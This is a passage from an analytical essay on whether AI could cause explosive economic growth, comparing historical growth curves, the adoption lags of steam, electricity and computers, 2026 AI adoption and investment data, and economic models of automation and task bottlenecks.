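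People make inventions, and there were few people for most of prehistory, so counting doublings is a more plausible way to time inventions than counting centuries. But the 24 to 42 percent in the table comes from only one or two events, and two past modes are too few to show that modes last a typical number of doublings.

### The record of curves that reach infinity

Mark Fisher and John Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, object to this whole way of forecasting. They argue that people who disagree about whether AI will transform society often disagree more about history than about the technology. They also think science cannot settle how far back forecasters should look or what shape of curve to expect.

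Their main example is a dispute between Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who works at Google, and the forecaster Theodore Modis. Kurzweil accepts that each technology eventually levels off, but he believes new ones take over and keep overall progress exponential, a pattern he traces back to the Big Bang. Modis sees the same data as the middle of an S-curve, which rises steeply and then flattens. An S-curve looks much like an exponential before it bends, so the data they share cannot show which of them is right.

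Fisher and Severini also criticise the sceptics, including Modis, who in 2005 fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72 percent of the population. The share in the United States is now about 92 percent. An S-curve suits a quantity with a natural ceiling, such as the share of people online, but Modis still got the ceiling wrong, and nobody knows whether technology as a whole has one.

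Curves that run to infinity have a longer record of failure. The historian Henry Adams noticed that coal output doubled regularly and extended the pattern to human thought. In 1909 he predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to world population and, apparently as a joke, chose Friday 13 November 2026 as the day it would become infinite. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) includes a simple hyperbola that accounts for 99.6 percent of the variation in world output between the year 1 and 1973, but it becomes infinite in 1987. Hanson also fitted a hyperbola, as an alternative to his own model. It had an average error of 10 percent and reached infinity in 2004.

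| Curve | Quantity | Becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| Adams (1909) | Technological progress | by 2025 |
| Von Foerster and colleagues (1960) | World population | November 2026 |
| Simple hyperbola for the years 1–1973 | World output | 1987 |
| Hanson's rival model | World output | 2004 |
| Roodman | World output | 2047 |

A close fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because a fit measured in dollars depends mostly on the last few points. On the simple hyperbola, output in 1973 was about 140 times output in the year 1. *A Compact Mathematical Model* later explains world output with a squared hyperbola instead. A squared hyperbola is equivalent to setting B to 0.5, close to Roodman's estimate, and would result if output per person rose in proportion to population.

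Fisher and Severini's criticism applies to Hanson and Roodman as well as to Kurzweil. Hanson's forecast ranges from weeks to years depending on the formula he chooses. Roodman is more careful because his model specifies how large random deviations should be, which let him discover that it does poorly on the nineteenth century and on recent decades. But he could not have used a statistical test to choose 10,000 BCE as his starting point. A forecaster who starts with American output per person in 1880 is also extrapolating, and gets growth of 2 percent a year.

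Growth figures can count against a trend, even though a forecaster cannot prove in advance that it will continue, so it goes too far to treat the shape of the curve as a matter of belief. For example, Roodman's curve puts world output at about $500 trillion in 2037, in 1990 dollars, compared with about $125 trillion if growth stays at 3 percent a year.

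## How long new technology takes to raise output

Curves fitted to world output don't account for how long firms take to put an invention to use. The argument that AI will be slow to raise output depends on this lag. Its standard examples are steam, electricity and computers, which each took decades to raise output much. Some economies have grown quickly. The American economy grew more than 10 percent a year during the Second World War, and Chinese income per person grew about 8 percent a year for over four decades. But both grew mostly by putting more people to work or adopting known methods, which is quicker than learning to use something new.

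### Steam

Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated how many percentage points steam added each year to the growth of British output per worker:

| | Stationary engines | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

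The yearly figures add up to about 21 percentage points over 150 years, and only one of those points came before 1830.

Crafts counted the gains from workers having more steam power and from that power becoming cheaper. Between 1870 and 1910, horsepower per worker grew 3.9 percent a year and income from steam engines was 2.2 percent of national income, so the extra power added about 0.09 percentage points a year to growth (3.9 × 0.022). The yearly cost of one horsepower also fell from £7.9 to £4.0 in constant prices. On nearly 10 million horsepower, that saved £38 million, or 1.8 percent of national output, which added another 0.05 points a year over the 40 years.

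Steam added little to output before 1830 because Britain had few engines. That year, 61 years after Watt's patent, steam engines supplied no more power than waterwheels and made up about 1.5 percent of the country's capital. A horsepower of steam cost a Manchester mill as much in 1830 as in 1800. The cost was then a third lower by 1850 and 60 percent lower by 1870, as better boilers made high-pressure steam practical. Even in 1870, mines and cotton mills had almost half of all steam power, and farms had hardly any.

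Most of the rise after 1830 came from railways. The Liverpool and Manchester line opened that year, and by 1855 Britain's railway capital was worth 30 percent of a year's national output. Crafts puts the lag at about 80 years, counting from Watt's engine, but it was 20 years or less counting from the first major railway. People may take a long time to find the most valuable use of a general-purpose technology but then adopt that use quickly.

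These estimates leave out indirect effects, such as factories moving to cities once they no longer needed a river for power. Crafts thinks such effects were negligible before 1850 and larger afterwards, so including them would put even more of steam's contribution after 1850.

### Electricity

Electricity took about 40 years to give its main boost to American growth. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to drive machines in 1883. But in 1899, according to the economic historian Paul David (1990), electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power for factory machinery, and 3 percent of homes had electric light. The motors' share of factory power rose to just over 50 percent in 1919 and nearly 80 percent in 1929.

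David's explanation is that factories had to change their layout before electricity could help them much. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes how they did so:

1. Before electricity, a steam engine or waterwheel turned metal shafts that ran the length of each ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The shafts turned all day, however few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.
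2. Owners first replaced the engine with one or two large motors and kept the shafts and belts. At a Connecticut textile mill in 1895, a single motor drove 1,200 looms.
3. They then divided the machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft.
4. Eventually they gave each machine its own motor and got rid of the shafts.

Factories with overhead shafts had to place machines in rows beneath them, in buildings strong enough to support the shafts. Separate motors let managers arrange machines in the order of the work, in a lighter, single-story building, and alter one department without stopping the others.

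The gains arrived in the 1920s. According to the figures Devine uses, American manufacturers produced 64 percent more in 1929 than in 1919, with 5 percent fewer hours of work and only 8 percent more capital. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) estimates that total factor productivity in manufacturing grew more than 5 percent a year in that decade, after growing less than 1 percent a year for about thirty years.

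Owners had good reasons to wait. Scrapping factories that still worked would have lost them money. Electricity from central power stations became much cheaper only after about 1914, and many firms had no need to build new plants until the investment boom of the 1920s.

The surge had other causes besides electricity. The United States had ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to other prices, than a decade earlier. That gave employers a reason to save labour, as the loss of men to the navy had done for English farmers. Ford's assembly-line methods were also spreading. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of industries, which suggests a general cause, but that could be either cheap power or expensive labour. David and Wright also found that industries that electrified more got more output from their capital. This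 is more specific evidence for electricity, but it is only a correlation.

### Computers

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that people could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. This became known as the Solow paradox. Crafts compared steam with estimates for American computers, software and telecommunications by the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel. All figures are percentage points a year:

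| | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per hour | 1.36 | 1.54 | 2.43 |
| From firms buying the equipment | 0.41 | 0.46 | 1.02 |
| From makers producing it more efficiently | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Total from information technology | 0.68 | 0.87 | 1.79 |

When Solow made his remark, information technology accounted for half of the growth in American output per hour. People overlooked it because growth from other sources was so weak. Its contribution was already larger than steam's ever was in Britain, and Crafts suggests that the real puzzle is why economists expected so much more. American statisticians adjust computer prices for improvements in quality, which favours computers in this comparison, but Crafts estimates that the effect is small.

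Output per hour grew about one percentage point a year faster in 1996–2001 than in 1974–90, and information technology accounts for all of the increase. More than 40 percent of the technology's contribution in the later period came from making the equipment rather than using it, so a country that imported its computers would have missed that part.

The boom did not last. Syverson (2022) reported in a talk, *The Productivity J-Curve*, that productivity growth slowed after 2004 in 27 of 32 rich countries. In Australia, growth in output per hour fell from 2.2 percent a year in 1995–2004 to 1.2 percent in 2005–21. Krugman (2026) thinks, in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, that forecasters should give the boom's early end as much weight as the slow start of electricity. He also points out that the large productivity boom after the Second World War did not depend on radical new technologies.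 A long delay therefore does not guarantee a large or lasting rise in productivity.

### The productivity J-curve

Part of the delay may be an error in the statistics. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) argue that firms adopting a general-purpose technology spend heavily on training and new ways of working. These are investments, like a new building, but national accounts mostly omit them.

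Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit of goods a year. It buys an AI system, and 20 of the workers spend the next year retraining staff and reorganising the work. In the third year everybody returns to making goods, and output rises to 110. (The cost of the system itself is left out to keep the example simple.)

| Year | Goods produced | Unrecorded investment | Measured productivity | True productivity |
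|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 80 | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| 3 | 110 | 0 | 110 | 106 |

In the second year, measured productivity falls 20 percent, although the workers are producing something as valuable as goods. In the third year, it rises 38 percent, partly because of the return on the earlier investment. If the new skills and routines earn 20 percent a year, they contribute 4 units, and the firm is really getting 110 units from inputs worth 104. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs above its true level, roughly in the shape of a J.

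Brynjolfsson and colleagues used share prices to estimate the missing investment. Suppose two firms are alike except that one owns an extra $1 million of computers, and investors value that firm at $3 million more. The other $2 million is presumably the value of the skills and routines that go with the computers. This inference fails if investors are paying for market power or are too optimistic.

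With this correction, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that American productivity was 11.3 percent above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017. Official statistics therefore understated annual growth by about 0.3 percentage points between those dates, which is too little to explain a slowdown as large as Australia's. The researchers found that AI's effect on the error was still small but growing.

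Adopting a new technology can also reduce output for a while. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites Census Bureau data showing that manufacturers that adopted AI had production disruptions before most of them improved. It suggests that software companies are now at the low point of the same pattern. This is hard to check early on, because a technology that never raises output would also begin with disruption and weak productivity figures.

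### American output during the Second World War

American output rose by about 90 percent between 1939 and 1944, according to the government's current estimates. It rose 63 percent between 1940 and 1945, or 10 percent a year, according to the older figures Devine uses. Factories made about 2,000 military aircraft in 1939 and about 96,000 in 1944, so aircraft production more than doubled each year on average.

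Much of the labour had been idle. In 1939 more than 9 million Americans were unemployed, counting those on government relief projects, or about one in six of those who wanted work. By 1944 fewer than a million were. The number of people with jobs or in uniform grew from about 46 million to 65 million, and the fall in unemployment accounted for nearly half of the increase. Most of the rest were women, teenagers and older people who had not been looking for work. The larger workforce accounts for slightly more than half of the growth in output. The average factory week also lengthened from about 38 hours to 45, which could account for about another quarter if other workers' hours rose as much.

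Government orders brought these workers into the factories. Military spending rose from under 2 percent of national output to about 40 percent. Manufacturers took little risk because they had a guaranteed buyer and the government paid for about two thirds of the new industrial plant. In February 1942 the government stopped civilian car production, and carmakers used their existing plants, machine tools and managers to make tanks, trucks and aircraft engines. Conversion had limits, and Ford built a new factory for heavy bombers at Willow Run, Michigan. Work began in 1941, but the factory did not reach its target of one bomber an hour until 1944, despite nearly unlimited money and official priority.

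It would make little sense to give idle labour, converted plants and state orders separate percentages, since the orders are what put the workers into the plants. It is easier to separate extra inputs from higher productivity. Devine's figures for manufacturing allow a comparison of 1937 with 1948, which avoids the distortions of wartime prices:

| | 1919–29 | 1937–48 |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | −5% | +50% |
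| Capital | +8% | +41% |
| Output | +64% | +78% |
| Output per hour | +72% | +19% |

Output grew by similar amounts in the 1920s and between 1937 and 1948. In the 1920s manufacturers learned to get more from the same inputs, but in the later period they mostly used more inputs, including idle workers, whom an economy can add only once. In 1950 American output was still 5 percent below its 1945 level, so the war raised output without a lasting increase in its growth rate.

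### Catch-up growth in China

China's rapid growth lasted much longer. Tooze, in *Modern growth surges*, quotes the economist Branko Milanović's growth rates for three countries during their fastest periods. The last column follows from them:

| | Period | Growth in income per person | Total rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1978–2022 | 8.1% a year | 31-fold |
| Japan | 1952–91 | 7.1% a year | 15-fold |
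| United States | 1865–1914 | 1.3% a year | 1.9-fold |

Some economists think China's official statistics exaggerate its growth. But even at 7 percent a year, income per person would have risen almost 20-fold.

The United States grew slowly by comparison because it was close to the limit of what anyone knew how to do. Copying is faster than inventing because the copier can skip the designs that failed. British and American engineers spent more than a century making Newcomen's engine efficient, and manufacturers then spent four decades learning how to lay out an electric factory. A Chinese company in the 1980s could buy the machines and the factory plans together. China could also build power stations, motorways and telephone networks at the same time, although richer countries had to invent them one after another.

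Catch-up growth also comes from moving people into more productive work. Suppose 70 percent of workers are farmers who each produce 1 unit a year, and the others work in factories and produce 5 units each. If 2 percent of the workforce moves from farms to factories every year, national output initially grows 3.6 percent a year, even though neither farms nor factories have become more productive.

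Both sources of growth eventually run out, because a country approaching the leaders has fewer methods left to copy and fewer farmers left to move. A country with a twentieth of the leaders' income would take about 52 years to catch up if it grew 8 percent a year and they grew 2 percent. After that, it would have to wait for new inventions, as the leaders do.

AI could speed up both the copying of existing methods and the invention of new ones. If a chatbot teaches an average accountant the methods of the best ones, the gain resembles catch-up growth, which can be quick but ends once most accountants work that way. Only new knowledge can keep raising what the best firms are able to do.

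### How fast an economy can physically expand

The two cases show that factories, roads and power stations can be built fast enough for a whole economy to grow 8 to 10 percent a year. That is four or five times the usual rate in rich countries, so construction time alone does not keep their growth at 2 percent. Neither case comes near sustained explosive growth of 20 to 30 percent a year.

A large obstacle to explosive growth is the capital it would need. Suppose an economy uses $3 of buildings and equipment to produce $1 of output a year. To grow 10 percent a year, it has to add capital worth 30 percent of its output, on top of replacing what wears out. To grow 30 percent a year, it would have to add capital worth 90 percent of its output, leaving people almost nothing to live on. China invested more than 40 percent of its output when it was growing fastest, which is an exceptional share.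 Explosive growth would therefore require equipment that produces much more per dollar than today's.

Aircraft production grew much faster than the whole economy because the industry was small at first and could take workers, aluminium and machine tools from other industries. AI companies can likewise obtain chips, electricians and power that other buyers would have used. An entire economy has no other industries to take resources from, and a rich country with about 4 percent unemployment has few idle workers to hire. Whether machines could replace the missing workers is a separate question.

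### AI adoption and its effects in late 2026

A quarter of American businesses now use AI, according to Census Bureau figures reported in IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026). Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* uses the same survey and puts the share at about 17 percent in November 2025. Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026) puts it at about 41 percent among firms with at least 250 employees.

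AI has spread faster than electric motors did, but the two are measured differently. The survey counts any business that has used AI in the previous two weeks, however little, whereas David's figure for 1899 is the share of factory power that came from electric motors. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) allows a closer comparison. It surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69 percent of the firms used AI. The executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, about 4 percent of a 40-hour week. By this rough measure, AI's share of office work is about the same as electric motors' share of American factory power in 1899.

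AI's effects on business results are still small. Nine in ten of these executives reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent in total over the next three years. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found that large companies that use AI more do not consistently have higher revenue per employee. This is weak evidence about AI's effect, since firms with less productive workers may have been keener to adopt it.

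Investment in AI has grown much faster than its results. The newsletter Understanding AI (2026) reports that Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft made capital investments equal to 2.3 percent of American output in the first nine months of 2026, up from 1.33 percent in 2025. It found no twentieth-century precedent and suggests that the only comparable American boom may be the railway boom after the Civil War. The figures include some spending abroad but leave out many other companies that are investing in AI.

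AI investment is closer to railway investment in yearly spending than in the stock of capital it builds up. Britain's railways were worth 30 percent of its national output after 25 years, and track and tunnels last for decades. If AI equipment lasts five years on average, investing 2.3 percent of output a year would never build up a stock worth more than about 12 percent of output. To build up a stock as large as the railways', companies would have to spend far more or make equipment last longer.

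Warren and Gildea (2026), in *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, report that three in four technology booms that needed large physical construction ended in a bust. In those busts, share prices fell by a median of 58 percent within three years. The one important difference they see is that AI companies already have paying customers. They estimate that revenue from AI infrastructure covers 143 percent of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service, but must grow 64 percent a year to cover those planned for the next two years. Railways kept running after their investors lost money, so an AI crash would slow construction without showing that the technology was useless.

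Building data centres raises national output while the spending lasts. Goldman Sachs' chief economist expects this boost to peak in late 2026 or early 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026). Construction counts towards output even if nobody later uses the data centre productively, so this growth is not evidence that AI has made firms more efficient.

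### Whether organisations set the pace

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine to support their view that people and organisations will set the pace. AI may speed up drug discovery, but a new drug still has to go through years of clinical trials. In an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that in fields where mistakes can kill people, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention.

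Their position allows for faster change than it might seem to. They treat obstacles such as clinical trials as problems to work on, asking whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing and whether regulators could change their procedures. The length of the delay then depends partly on what governments decide, so we can't assume that AI will have the same lag as electricity.

Factory owners could buy good electric motors by the 1890s, but most of the gains came after they had reorganised their factories, and many reorganised only when they needed a new building. Companies today similarly have job descriptions, approval procedures and old software that still work well enough, and replacing them costs money even if the AI is free.

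AI reaches most firms through computers and internet connections they already have, so its users do not need new wires or machinery on their premises. In September 2026, less than four years after ChatGPT came out, 1.2 billion people were using it every week. Electric light had reached only 3 percent of American homes 17 years after Edison began selling power.

AI can also do some of the work of adoption, unlike the electric motor, which could not draw up plans for a better factory. AI can write the software that connects it to a company's records, convert old programs, draft new procedures and answer employees' questions. Each improvement in AI could therefore shorten the time firms need to adopt it.

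How much time AI saves depends on what causes the delay. Suppose a hospital needs two years to connect an AI system to its records and then three years to test it, settle who is liable for errors and reorganise its staff. If AI cuts the software work by 90 percent, the whole process takes 3.2 years instead of five. AI could also shorten the other three years, but redesigning an organisation is a long task without a clear test of success. Kapoor and colleagues find that AI systems are much weaker at such tasks than at ones where a computer can check the answer.

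The way businesses use AI today fits this distinction. Software is easy to test, and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, accounted for 63 percent of the text that the company's business users processed in July 2026. Only 17 percent of those users had used it. British steam power was similarly concentrated in 1870, when mines and cotton mills had almost half of it.

AI may spread fastest through new firms, because they can organise their work around it from the start, as the builders of new factories did with electricity in the 1920s. Yotzov and colleagues found that younger firms already use AI more than older ones. But new firms have to win customers before they can affect national output, and in fields such as medicine and banking they also need permission to operate.

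Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, notes that computers raised productivity sooner than steam did and suggests that AI may be quicker still. The lags do seem to shrink, from about 80 years for steam to 40 for electricity and perhaps 25 for computers, counting from the first microprocessor in 1971 to the boom of the mid-1990s. But the lags are much longer if steam is counted from Newcomen's engine instead of Watt's, or computers from the first commercial models of the early 1950s. For AI, if the lag is 12 years, large gains should have appeared in 2024 counting from AlexNet (2012), but are not due until 2034 counting from ChatGPT (2022).

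According to IBTimes UK's *'AI Labor Disruption'* (2026), Goldman Sachs' economists' baseline forecast is that AI will eventually raise productivity in rich countries by 15 percent, with a transition of about ten years. If the whole gain came in that decade, AI would add about 1.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth. That is nearly four times what steam added in its best period, and slightly less than information technology added in the late 1990s.

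## Whether AI could remove labour as the limit on growth

A rich country with 4 percent unemployment cannot find enough people for explosive growth, but it might build enough machines if AI could do people's work. Some forecasters support this idea with an analogy to the Industrial Revolution:

1. Land limited output before industrialisation because its supply was fixed.
2. Coal and steam reduced the economy's need for land, and growth sped up.
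3. Labour limits output today because the number of workers grows slowly.
4. AI could do the work that now needs people, and companies can build as many AI systems as they can pay for.
5. Therefore growth could speed up again.

### How well the analogy holds

There is good evidence that land became less of a limit on English output during the Industrial Revolution. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that 1 percent more land would have raised output by 0.54 percent before 1760 but only about half as much by 1860, probably partly because of coal. Even so, annual growth in output per person rose by at most one percentage point. A one-point rise today would take American growth from about 2 percent a year to 3.

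Labour now matters about as much to output as land did before 1760. American workers receive roughly 60 percent of national income. If wages equal what an extra hour of work adds to output, 1 percent more labour would raise output by about 0.6 percent.

But people use labour in many more ways than they used land. Once households burned coal, the woodland that had supplied their fuel could become pasture or fields. An AI system that drafts contracts frees lawyers for other work, but few could quickly become electricians or nurses.

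The weakest premise is that AI could replace labour in general. Supporters of the analogy concede that labour's share of income has not fallen much in the 2020s, though it should eventually fall a lot if machines take over most work.

But a steady labour share is poor evidence against automation. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines performed 33 percent of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Labour's share of income fell only from 65 to 58 percent in that time. As machines improved, the tasks they did became cheaper, so a growing share of spending went to the tasks that people still did. The task figures are rough because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks firms had automated.

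Some supporters propose measuring labour's share across the AI supply chain instead. An AI company might pay 10 cents of each dollar of revenue to its own staff, spend 60 cents on computing and keep the rest, so labour's share looks like 10 percent. But if half the cost of computing goes to the people who design chips, build data centres and run power stations, the true share is 40 percent. Nobody seems to have published a serious estimate for the whole chain. A steady fall in this share would be evidence that AI can expand without a matching increase in workers, but AI would have to become a large part of the economy before this affected national growth much.

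### Why replacing labour could speed up growth

Economists call machines an accumulable input because a country can add to them by investing more of its output, which it cannot do with workers. In a standard model where machines have a weight of one third, doubling the machines without adding workers raises output by only 26 percent. Each further doubling adds the same 26 percent but requires twice as many new machines as the one before. If machines could do all the work, doubling them would double output, and the economy could keep reinvesting without running short of workers.

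That alone would not make growth explosive. The growth rate would be the share of output invested, divided by the capital needed per dollar of yearly output, minus the share of capital that wears out each year:

| | Ordinary capital | Cheap AI workers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of output invested | 20% | 20% |
| Capital per $1 of yearly output | $3.00 | $0.50 |
| Capital that wears out each year | 5% | 20% |
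| Growth per year | 1.7% | 20% |

The second column describes AI workers that each need $30,000 of equipment and produce $60,000 of output a year. An economy of such workers would grow 20 percent a year even without better technology, provided each new worker's output was worth as much as the last one's. A fully automated economy built from ordinary capital would grow more slowly than the United States does now. The case for explosive growth therefore depends on AI workers being cheap to equip as well as capable.

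Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* argues that AI could remove labour as the limit on growth. If computing costs no more than it does today, and running an AI worker takes about as much computation as a human brain, firms would spend most of their extra income on digital workers, and the effective workforce would grow by more than 10 percent a year. Epoch AI acknowledges that the computing cost of an AI system that could replace a person is very uncertain.

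#### Automated research

Research could add a second feedback loop. New ideas get harder to find, and Jones and Tonetti assume that each doubling of the stock of ideas takes eight times as much research as the last. The number of human researchers has never grown fast enough to keep up with that for long. But in the version of their model based on American private business, doubling the stock of ideas also makes machines about 17 times as productive at each task. If machines did all the work, each doubling would therefore raise output by more than enough to supply the extra research needed for the next.

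If people still do some essential tasks, the 17-fold gain in machine productivity produces a smaller gain in output, and the feedback may be too weak to sustain itself. Similarly, in research, an AI system that proposes a thousand experiments a day saves little time if a laboratory can run only ten.

#### The models

Davidson brought these ideas together in 2021 and judged explosive growth by 2100 plausible but far from certain. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed the arguments and added a third possible cause, a temporary burst of growth if AI took over many tasks within a short period. They found that growth models usually predict explosive growth once AI can do most or all tasks, and that this result holds under many changes to the assumptions.

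They also examined nine objections. According to Discover, they gave regulation up to a one-in-three chance of preventing explosive growth. They thought the difficulty of building capable robots would probably only delay explosive growth. Physical limits seemed remote to them, since sunlight reaching the Earth carries at least a thousand times the power people use. Overall, they considered explosive growth this century about as likely as not.

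Growiec and Prettner explain why full automation would be a break with the past. When the elasticity of substitution between machines and labour is below one, machines cannot easily replace workers, and adding machines alone cannot sustain growth. If AI raised the elasticity far enough above one, adding machines alone could sustain it. They think growth might then approach the rate at which computing power has historically accumulated, 20 to 30 percent a year. Their model assumes that energy and other equipment would be plentiful enough to keep up. The computer industry reached that rate while it was a small buyer of electricity and metals, but a whole economy growing that fast would need far more of both.

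A later model, in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, suggests that explosive growth might not require full automation, a result that surprised Epoch AI's own researchers. In the model, growth exceeds 20 percent a year once AI can do about 30 percent of economically useful tasks, and 30 percent a year once it can do somewhere between 50 and 70 percent of them.

### The bottleneck calculation

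The usual objection is that the tasks AI cannot do will hold back the rest. In a hypothetical economy, every task has equal weight, AI automates 80 percent of them, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. Output is then 1 / (0.8/A + 0.2/N), where A and N are the amounts of automated and non-automated work done, each equal to 1 at the start.

If the 80 percent of tasks that are automated become ten times as productive, output rises to 1 ÷ (0.8/10 + 0.2/1), or about 3.6 times its old level. If those tasks become free and unlimited, the first term disappears and output is 1 ÷ 0.2, only five times its old level. At that point the tasks humans still do limit output, and further improvement in AI at the other 80 percent makes no difference.

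However, a fivefold rise over 15 years is still about 11 percent a year, so bottlenecks of this size would not rule out double-digit growth for a while. Growth from this source would end when output reached the ceiling. AI would have greatly raised the level of output, but growth would accelerate permanently only if automation kept spreading to the remaining tasks or people became better at them.

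The ceiling also depends on what happens to the workers AI displaces. The figures above assume that they do nothing. In the table, some of them move to the remaining tasks and do them as well as the people already there:

| Displaced workers who move | None | Half | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tasks ten times as productive | 3.6-fold | 6.8-fold | 8.3-fold |
| Automated tasks free | 5-fold | 15-fold | 25-fold |

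A 25-fold rise over 15 years is 24 percent a year, which is explosive growth even though people still do a fifth of all tasks. The case is extreme because it requires four fifths of the workforce to change jobs without losing any skill, but it shows that retraining can affect growth as much as further progress in AI.

The elasticity matters just as much. If displaced workers do not move, making 80 percent of tasks free multiplies output as follows:

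| Elasticity of substitution | Rise in output | Growth per year over 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2-fold | 4.7% |
| 0.5 | 5-fold | 11% |
| 0.75 | 125-fold | 38% |

Economists do not know which row is right. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.5 but notes that estimates range from below one to above one. The figure may also rise over time, because people find ways to do without whatever is scarce. British builders replaced timber with brick when coal made bricks cheap. A hospital that cannot hire enough nurses might likewise redesign its wards to need fewer nurses.

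### Jones on weak links

Jones and Tonetti call tasks that limit output "weak links" and assume an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between tasks. Software accounts for about 2 percent of American output, so at that elasticity unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1 percent. Even if infinitely productive AI did all the cognitive work that earns half of American wages, output would rise only about 18 percent.

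In these calculations, displaced workers stay idle. If everyone who lost a cognitive job moved to other work at the same pay and did it equally well, the second figure would be about 48 percent instead of 18, but the gain would still happen only once.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) presents the argument to a wider audience in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. He expects AI to be the most transformative technology of the modern era and thinks it distinctly possible that growth will accelerate. But he notes that people have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as they did in the 1970s without being 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide, for example, which matrix the computer should invert, even though it can do the inversion almost instantly.

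Conversable Economist quotes Jones's list of inventions from the past 150 years, including electric light, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet, none of which changed America's long-run growth rate. Perhaps the country needed all of them just to keep growing at 2 percent. In that case, AI might be another such invention, and growth could stay at 2 percent.

Jones and Tonetti's history of automation supports a more hopeful view. They estimate that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the same task. If American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they had, they would have lost 87 percent of their later growth in total factor productivity. Most of that growth came from automating new tasks, which AI could speed up.

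The estimates depend heavily on ChatGPT's answers about past automation. If firms automated tasks only half as fast as ChatGPT reported, the estimated minimum advantage of machines in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

They ran their model forward in two versions. In one, machines keep improving as they have in American business generally. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry:

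| | Like past business | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' advantage over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | 13% by 2040 |
| Income becomes infinite | not this century | about 2060 |

In the business version, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than it would be if growth never accelerated. The path is almost the same for the next 75 years whether or not machines can eventually do every task, so steady growth in the coming decades would not rule out explosive growth later. The computer-industry version starts with growth at about twice its actual rate, so it describes an economy that has already departed from its historical trend.

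### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

Charles Jones also worked on a model with much faster growth. He, Korinek and three colleagues wrote *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company. They considered three possibilities without attaching probabilities to them. The shares of tasks and the unemployment rates are from Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026):

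| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks AI does | 4% | 12% | nearly a third |
| Output compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| Unemployment | little change | 4.6% | nearly 12% |

In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15 percent a year in 2030 and labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent. The 32 percent gain in output is well below the limit given by the bottleneck formula, under which making a third of tasks free at an elasticity of 0.5 would raise output by half. Growth is this fast because AI takes over the work in only a few years.

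The model covers only cognitive work and assumes no rapid progress in robotics, which is why it stops at 2030. Automated research adds well under 1 percent to labour productivity by then, partly because researchers still need physical experiments. Korinek and colleagues think this estimate is probably too low, since the model omits some ways research and automation could speed each other up.

Anthropic's Jack Clark cited the extreme scenario's figure of $44 trillion for American output at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and World Bank, according to *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* in Financial Express. He admitted that the figure sounded far-fetched but said it followed from the technology continuing to improve. The scenario also requires firms to hand almost half of today's cognitive work to AI by 2030, much faster than they reorganised around steam or electricity.

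### Moll and Imas on double-digit growth

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collected predictions for the decade to 2035. People who work in AI often forecast growth of more than 10 percent a year, while economists' estimates of AI's effect on growth are mostly below 3 percentage points a year. For example, *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) used earlier technological revolutions to estimate that AI would add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points to productivity growth.

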